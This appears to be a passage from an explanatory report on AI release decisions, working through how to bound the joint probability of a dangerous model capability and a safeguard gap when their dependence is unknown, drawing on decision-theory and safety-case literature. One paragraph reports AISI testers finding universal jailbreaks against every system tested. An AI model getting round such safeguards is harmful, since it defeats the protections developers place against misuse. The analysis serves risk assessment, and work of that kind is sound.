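Some measures of a model do not move together much. Researchers at Princeton University found that over 24 months of model development, agents' accuracy rose steadily while their reliability, which includes consistency, robustness and safety, improved only a little. On open-ended tasks, reliability barely improved. An evaluator who learned that a new model was very accurate would therefore have little reason to change her estimate of how consistently it behaves.

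Safeguards can also improve as models become more capable. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, describes AISI's search for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. The time testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. If developers protect their more dangerous models better, learning that C is true could even lower the probability of a gap. But AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, and protection varied between companies.

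Trends across models don't apply directly to the evaluator's model. She already knows who built it and when, and her probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10 should reflect this. Multiplying them is wrong only if the results are still dependent given those facts. Any remaining dependence may be weaker than a trend over several generations of models suggests, whether the trend is towards weaker monitoring or stronger safeguards.

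An evaluator can also reduce some of the dependence by choosing judges whose errors are less correlated, which would help more than choosing them by company. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The least correlated pair was equivalent to 1.7 independent judges, and the most correlated pair to only 1.2.

She can't change how the capability relates to the safeguard. If C is skill at finding software flaws and the safeguard is software, she should expect a capable model to find more gaps, so she has good reason to revise her bets on G when she learns C. If C is knowledge of chemistry and G is a lapse in how the developer checks its customers' identities, the capability has little obvious bearing on the gap. She would then worry mainly about common causes, such as the grader, the testers and a rushed release.

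## What can be said when the dependence is unknown

An evaluator may look hard for links between C and G and still not know how strong they are. She suspects that a capable model would find more gaps, but she can't put a number on the effect. Her separate probabilities for C and G still limit the probability of both together, and sometimes those limits are enough for a decision.

### The limits that two marginals set

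Write a for the probability of C, b for the probability of G, and x for the unknown probability that both are true. Once x is fixed, so is the rest of the table:

| | G | No G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | x | a − x | a |
| No C | b − x | 1 − a − b + x | 1 − a |
| Total | b | 1 − b | 1 |

No cell can be negative. Because of "C only" and "G only", x can't exceed a or b. Because of "neither", x can't be less than a + b − 1. Therefore

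max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(C and G) ≤ min(a, b).

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds. With probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.10. It is 0 if a gap never occurs with a capable model, and 0.10 if every gap occurs with one.

The expected utility of release is 10 − 200x, which can be anywhere from −10 to 10, so the marginals don't determine the decision. Other marginals could. If G had a probability of 0.04, the joint probability could not exceed 0.04, and release would have an expected utility of at least 2 however C and G were related. It makes sense to do this calculation before investigating the dependence.

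Partial knowledge of the dependence narrows the range. An evaluator who is sure that the capability doesn't make a gap less likely can raise the lower limit from 0 to 0.02. The range widens if she can say only that the probability of C is between 0.10 and 0.30 and that of G is between 0.05 and 0.15, since the joint probability can then be as high as 0.15. The sets of probabilities discussed earlier had a maximum of 0.045 for the same marginals because they all assumed that one source was in some sense irrelevant to the other.

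### Where the product misleads most

Suppose two safety claims each have a probability of 0.9, or two safeguards each fail with probability 0.1.

| | Lowest possible | Product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims are true | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Both safeguards fail | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Both rows could describe the same system. If each claim is that one of the safeguards works, the probability that both work is 0.80 plus the probability that both fail. When the dependence is unknown, each of these two probabilities can lie anywhere in a range 0.10 wide, which is small compared with 0.81 but very large compared with 0.01, their values under independence.

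How far multiplication can understate the risk of failure depends on whether a system needs all of its parts or only one. Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability 0.1. If the system needs both, it fails when at least one of them fails. Multiplying gives a probability of 0.19, close to the worst case of 0.20. If either safeguard is enough, the system fails only when both fail, and multiplying gives 0.01, a tenth of the worst case. The difference grows with the number of parts. If an argument needs seven claims, each with a probability of 0.993, the probability that at least one is false is 0.048 by multiplication and 0.049 at worst. If any one of ten safeguards would be enough and each fails with probability 0.1, the worst case is still 0.1, a billion times the product.

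The running example is the risky kind, because serious harm requires both C and G. The evaluator's estimate of 0.02 is a fifth of the highest joint probability consistent with her marginals.

### A product plus a dependence term

Bauch and Hartmann (2025), in *Dependence uncertainty*, which they revised in May 2026, build a theory of choice for someone in this position. They start from the set of all joint probabilities with given marginals. Each member of the set splits in exactly one way into the product of the marginals and a dependence term, which moves probability between cells without changing any total. With two possibilities on each side, a single number d describes the whole term:

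| | G | No G |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.02 + d | 0.18 − d |
| No C | 0.08 − d | 0.72 + d |

Here d can be anything from −0.02 to 0.08. The evaluator who multiplies has d = 0, and her colleague has d = 0.06. With three levels of capability, one number is no longer enough to describe the dependence. In the earlier example, the joint probabilities with a gap were 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02, and the products are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, so the dependence terms are −0.03, 0.03 and 0.

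If every possibility has some probability, the product lies strictly inside the set. The marginals alone therefore never exclude dependence in either direction.

Wrongly assuming independence can also make someone too cautious. Bauch and Hartmann describe the owner of a seaside house who gives fire and flood a probability of 0.1 each and treats them as independent, so she puts the probability of at least one at 0.19. Her insurer also gives each a probability of 0.1 but knows that the two tend to occur together. If the dependence term is 0.04, the probability of at least one disaster is only 0.15, and the insurer can overcharge her.

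The split also shows which decisions depend on d at all. Changing d changes the expected utility of an act by d times

u(C and G) − u(C only) − u(G only) + u(neither).

For release, this sum is −190 − 10 − 10 + 10 = −200, so the expected utility is 6 − 200d. When the sum is zero, Bauch and Hartmann call the act dependence-neutral. Suppose, for example, that a developer will pay 50 for retraining if C is true and 30 for repairs if G is true, and so 80 if both are. The expected cost is 0.20 × 50 + 0.10 × 30 = 13 for every possible d, so an evaluator estimating this budget needs only the marginals. Dependence matters when the combined effect of C and G differs from the sum of their separate effects.

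### Between the worst case and the best

Bauch and Hartmann ask for little from the agent. Her preferences must form an order, and she must satisfy the independence axiom for gambles when she compares dependence-neutral acts. If one of two acts is dependence-neutral and one of them is at least as good in every state, she must like that one at least as much. Together with two technical conditions, this holds exactly when she values each act f by

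V(f) = α(f) × (worst expected utility) + (1 − α(f)) × (best expected utility),

where the worst and best cases range over all joint probabilities with her marginals, and α(f) lies between 0 and 1. For release, V = 10 − 20α. The evaluator who multiplies has an α of 0.2 for this act, and her colleague has 0.8. A maxmin agent who considers every joint probability possible has an α of 1 and values release at −10.

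Since α can differ from act to act, the theory's axioms mostly just require each act's valuation to lie between its worst and best case. Stronger versions require the same α for acts exposed to dependence in the same way, such as release and release with a fixed fee of 3. Even these do not determine what an evaluator's α should be. The theory also assumes that the marginals are known, but her 0.20 and 0.10 are themselves judgements.

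A further axiom, Subspace Separation, removes the uncertainty about dependence. If two bets that depend only on the gap G are both changed to pay the same fixed amount whenever C is false, the axiom requires the agent to rank the changed bets as she ranked the originals. It requires the same with C and G exchanged. Bauch and Hartmann prove that a maxmin agent with known marginals satisfies the axiom exactly when she maximises expected utility with the product probability.

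If utility equals money, the earlier argument for Ceron and Vergopoulos's axiom also applies here, so a bet of 1 on "C and G" must be worth 0.02 to the agent. The proof needs two more steps.

1. A maxmin agent values a bet at its lowest probability, so 0.02 is the lowest probability of "C and G" in her set.
2. The same argument with "no gap" gives a lowest probability of 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 for "C only". Since C has probability 0.20, the highest probability of "C and G" is 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02.

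The lowest and highest figures both equal the product. Someone who doubts that C and G are unrelated has no reason to accept this axiom or the earlier ones for multiple priors. Bauch and Hartmann present it as a way to test whether people neglect dependence, and they cite experiments in which investors did so even when they knew that returns were linked.

### The price of dependence

The dependence premium measures an agent's attitude to dependence by the amount she would give up in every state to make the sources independent while keeping the same marginals. Bauch and Hartmann's example is a worker who owns shares in her own employer and so could lose her job and her savings together. If she exchanges the shares for those of an unrelated firm with the same expected return, she removes the dependence without changing the separate risks.

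When utility equals money, the premium for release is 6 − V, which is 0 for the evaluator who multiplies, 12 for her colleague and 16 for the maxmin agent who considers every joint probability. A developer could achieve something like independence by rebuilding its safeguards so that skill with software no longer helps a model get past them. The premium would correctly measure the value of that change only if the overall probability of a gap stayed at 0.10. It also overstates what the colleague would pay. Paying 12 would leave him with −6, and he can get 0 by withholding the model, so he would pay at most 6.

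The premium is negative for an act that benefits from the dependence. The colleague values a bet of 1 on "C and G" at 0.08 but would value it at only 0.02 if the events were independent, so he would want 0.06 in compensation. If a maxmin agent's set of probabilities includes the product, no act has a negative premium for her; otherwise, some act does.

The three bets that earlier distinguished the evaluator from her colleague, on C, on G and on both, also measure an expected utility maximiser's dependence term. If each bet pays one unit of utility, the term is the value of the joint bet minus the product of the other two values. For the colleague it is

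0.08 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.06.

Bauch and Hartmann suggest that a central bank could use this on a commercial bank that holds a country's bonds and has insured them with a firm that might fail in the same crisis. If the three prices give a term of zero, the commercial bank is ignoring the possibility that its insurance will fail when the bank needs it. A regulator could ask an AI developer the same three questions.

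The formula is unreliable for someone who is cautious about dependence. A maxmin agent who considers every joint probability possible values the bet on "C and G" at 0, which suggests a dependence term of −0.02. But she values the bet against "C and G" at 0.90, which suggests a joint probability of 0.10 and a dependence term of 0.08. Asking her to value both bets would reveal that she has no single joint probability in mind.

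### People who avoid bets on an unknown relation

*Ambiguous Correlation* (Epstein and Halevy, 2017; published in a journal in 2019) tested whether people mind this sort of ignorance. Participants knew only that each of two urns held two balls, each either red or black. One ball would be drawn from each urn. Participants chose between a bet that the ball from one urn was red and a bet that the two balls matched. They also chose between a bet that the ball from that same urn was black and a bet that the two balls differed.

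If someone strictly prefers the single-urn bet both times, no assignment of probabilities fits her choices. She would have to think red more probable than a match and black more probable than a difference, but the probabilities of red and black add up to 1, and so do those of a match and a difference. A belief that the urn contains mostly red balls would explain her first choice but make her second harder to explain. A better explanation is that she doesn't know how the contents of the two urns are related and prefers bets for which it doesn't matter.

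Epstein and Halevy varied the prizes to separate strict preference from indifference. In one version both bets paid $25, and in others one of them paid $26. A participant who took a $25 bet on one urn over a $26 bet on both clearly preferred the one-urn bet. They ran the experiment in 2013, 2014 and 2015. In 2015 they also had participants make 20 choices between each bet and sure amounts from $0 to $25, in case the first design was too complicated.

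Participants' choices responded to the missing information about how the urns were related. Epstein and Halevy also used a third urn, with one red and one black ball, to measure ordinary ambiguity aversion, and found that it only partly overlapped with aversion to the unknown relation. Participants didn't know the contents of either of the first two urns, so their preference for single-urn bets shows that the unknown relation bothered them more than the unknown contents did. This suggests that a developer's board might stay uneasy about a joint risk even after the evaluator has estimated both marginal probabilities precisely. But the experiment doesn't show that participants were right to be bothered, and small bets on coloured balls are very different from decisions to release a model.

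Epstein and Halevy connect this to investors who hold few stocks. An investor who suspects her model of returns omits a common factor may see little benefit in spreading her money over more companies. Adding safeguards has the same weakness, since the worst-case probability that all of them fail stays at 0.1 whether there are two or ten.

### Estimating the missing number

The evaluator's best option is often to estimate P(G given C) directly. Release breaks even at a joint probability of 0.05, and C has probability 0.20, so she needs to know only whether a gap is less than 25% likely when the model has the capability.

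Her other figures give her a check. The overall probability of a gap must satisfy

0.10 = 0.20 × P(G given C) + 0.80 × P(G given no C),

so P(G given C) can't be more than 0.50. If she thinks it is 0.40, she must also accept 0.025 for a model without the capability. If that seems too low, she should revise one of her estimates.

Evidence is hard to get because she considers the case only 20% likely, and she can't observe it at all if the model lacks the capability. She could have skilled people or a stronger model attack the safeguards instead, but either might find different gaps from those the model would find. If she can't estimate the probability of a gap given the capability, she may still be able to put an upper bound on it. For example, if she is confident that a gap is at most three times as likely with the capability as without it, the earlier formula gives a joint probability of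 at most 0.043, and release is worth at least 1.4.

### Adding doubts

A safety case whose conclusion needs several claims to be true can combine confidence in those claims without assuming anything about their dependence. The doubt in a claim is 1 minus its probability. The conclusion fails only if at least one claim is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the doubts. If two claims each have probability 0.9, the doubts add up to 0.2, so confidence in the conclusion is at least 0.8, which is again the lower Fréchet bound.

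Barrett and colleagues tried this "sum of doubts" method alongside multiplication on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They mistakenly state that the bound assumes independent claims. It holds for any kind of dependence, and it is exact when no two of the claims can be false together.

With their illustrative figures, multiplication gave a confidence of about 0.2 in the conclusion. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the method that adds them gave 0. Both answers are possible, since the true confidence could be anything from 0 to 0.6, the probability of the least certain component. At high confidence the two methods nearly agree. For an overall confidence of 0.95, each of the seven components needs about 0.993, or more exactly 0.99286 by adding doubts and 0.99270 by multiplying.

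An argument strong enough to justify a release therefore gains almost nothing from assuming independence, and may as well omit the assumption. When the claims are weak, summing the doubts quickly gives a lower bound of 0, which is useless. Barrett and colleagues also point out that both methods penalise thoroughness, because each extra claim with any doubt lowers the total confidence, even if it was added to make the reasoning more careful.

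### Fitting the formula to the argument

Barrett and colleagues took both methods from Assurance 2.0, a system for building and checking safety cases. Its developers have since changed their advice. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use, because both produce very low figures and largely ignore the structure of the argument. They now choose a formula according to how the claims support the conclusion. Their example has three claims with probabilities 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

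| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | at least 0.55 |
| All are necessary and independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
| All are necessary, and each builds on those before it | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers an equal share of the risks | average | 0.85 |
| Each addresses the whole conclusion, and the weaker ones add nothing new | highest | 0.90 |
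| Each addresses the whole conclusion, with independent doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 |

The doubt in the top row of the table is 150 times that in the bottom row, so choosing the right row matters far more than refining the three probabilities.

The calculation for claims that build on one another uses the general multiplication rule, with 0.89 and 0.95 as conditional probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this rule to the case that Barrett and colleagues studied, in which a developer must detect a new kind of attack, revise its safety case and take the system offline. The three confidences were 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56, which multiply to about 0.22. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this product is exact because the claims are already worded conditionally. For instance, the second claim concerns how fast the developer revises its safety case once it has detected an attack.

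Whether 0.81 can be used in the multiplication rule depends on how the estimator arrived at it. Even if the claim is worded as conditional on fast detection, she may have estimated how often the developer would revise its safety case in time after any detection, early or late. The rule requires the probability given fast detection, which may be higher because both steps may depend on the same budget and team.

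The last row of the table needs the most care because it multiplies doubts, and multiplication is most inaccurate when the numbers are small. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts raises the confidence to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this method can fail. For two claims at 49% each, the formula gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

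Their protection is a separate "sideclaim" that the two kinds of evidence are diverse and independent. They multiply the result by their confidence in that sideclaim. If their confidence is 90%, the total falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This is too pessimistic if independence is the only thing in doubt, because complete overlap would still leave 95%. Weighting the two cases by that confidence gives 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 99%. Still, the sideclaim puts the assumption in writing, where a reviewer can challenge it, and that should be easy when two AI tests share one grader.

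Averaging has a different fault, which is that the result depends on how the evidence is divided into claims. The safety researchers Graydon and Holloway pointed this out in earlier methods. One claim at 95% confidence and one at 50% average 72.5%. If someone splits the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%, although the evidence is the same. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that each smaller piece of evidence would deserve less confidence, but this relies on the assessor to lower the figures. They also reply that their method calculates confidence only after reviewers have accepted every claim as true.

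For complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts influence which others, with a conditional probability for each link. Their example, like Littlewood and Wright's, has a specification and a test oracle that may both be wrong. With invented figures, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, and requiring a specification that is easy to test reduces this to 13%. The network shows where a shared cause has its harmful effect, but it needs many more numbers. Modelling a rushed release as the common cause of C and G takes five probabilities instead of two, and nobody can derive the network automatically from the safety case. They trust the relationships that such a model reveals more than its exact output.

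### Bounds for larger models

Most risk models have more than two uncertain inputs, and analysts often know only a range or an average for each. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends the Fréchet bounds to this situation.

Probability bound analysis represents each poorly known input by a lower and an upper limit on its distribution. The analyst cuts the probability scale of each input into slices. Every combination of slices forms a cell, and she calculates the best and worst result the model can give in each cell. She knows the total probability of every slice but not how it divides among the cells. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the division that maximises the probability of a bad result and the one that minimises it. The running example has four cells, and the answer is again the range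 from 0 to 0.10.

Iskandar's illustration concerns an inspector who tests 10 animals from an imported herd. The uncertain inputs are the infection rate, the cost of an outbreak, and the two error rates of the diagnostic test. With 20 slices each, they make 160,000 cells. If all four inputs are independent, the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million lies between 0 and 0.477. Leaving open how the first two inputs relate to the test's error rates raises the upper limit to 0.525. (The two error rates are also correlated in that scenario, but this alone makes almost no difference.)

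In this example, vague marginals cause most of the uncertainty, and unknown dependence adds about a tenth to the upper limit. The calculations are approximate. Allowing any dependence between the two error rates should never narrow the range, but in Iskandar's results it lowers the upper limit from 0.477 to 0.475, so differences of that size are not meaningful.

The computation required grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs with only five slices each produce about 95 trillion cells, and the analyst has to find the model's best and worst result in every one. Iskandar suggests sampling the cells or replacing the model with a faster approximation, and says that the errors this would introduce still need study.

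### Deciding from a range

These bounds give the evaluator a range, and she needs a rule for acting on it. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (Pittarelli, 2013) shows how much the rule can matter. In its example, an object from a container is black with probability 0.7 and white with probability 0.3, and it is a sphere with probability 0.6 and a cylinder with probability 0.4. Someone must guess both properties. Guessing "white sphere" wins 540 if right and loses 50 if wrong, while "black cylinder" wins 10 or loses 1.

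If she follows the maximum entropy principle and multiplies the marginals, a white sphere has probability 0.18, and guessing "white sphere" has an expected value of about 56, the highest of any guess. But the marginals are consistent with any expected value from −50 to 127 for that guess. The expected value of "black cylinder" lies between 0.1 and 3.4, so a maxmin agent chooses it. Pittarelli prefers a rule proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which has the same form as Bauch and Hartmann's formula with one α for every act. Under this rule, she guesses "white sphere" as long as the weight on the worst case is below about 0.71.

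Caution can also be unreasonable. If one option is worth between 4.8 and 6 and another between 4.7 and 950, a maxmin agent takes the first because its minimum is 0.1 higher. In the release decision, she would withhold the model unless the probability of C or of G alone was below 0.05. In effect, she doesn't count it in the developer's favor that harm requires both. An evaluator who finds this too cautious has to say which joint probabilities she excludes, and why.

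She can also narrow the range by measuring sources together. Pittarelli shows that marginals for groups of variables never allow a wider range of joint probabilities than marginals for the same variables individually, though they are harder to obtain. Suppose harm also requires someone to attempt misuse, which has a probability of 0.50. The three separate marginals still allow a joint probability of up to 0.10. If deployment records show that a gap and an attempt occur together with probability 0.03, the probability of all three occurring together is at most 0.03. Release is then worth at least 4, even though she still doesn't know how the capability is related to either of the others.
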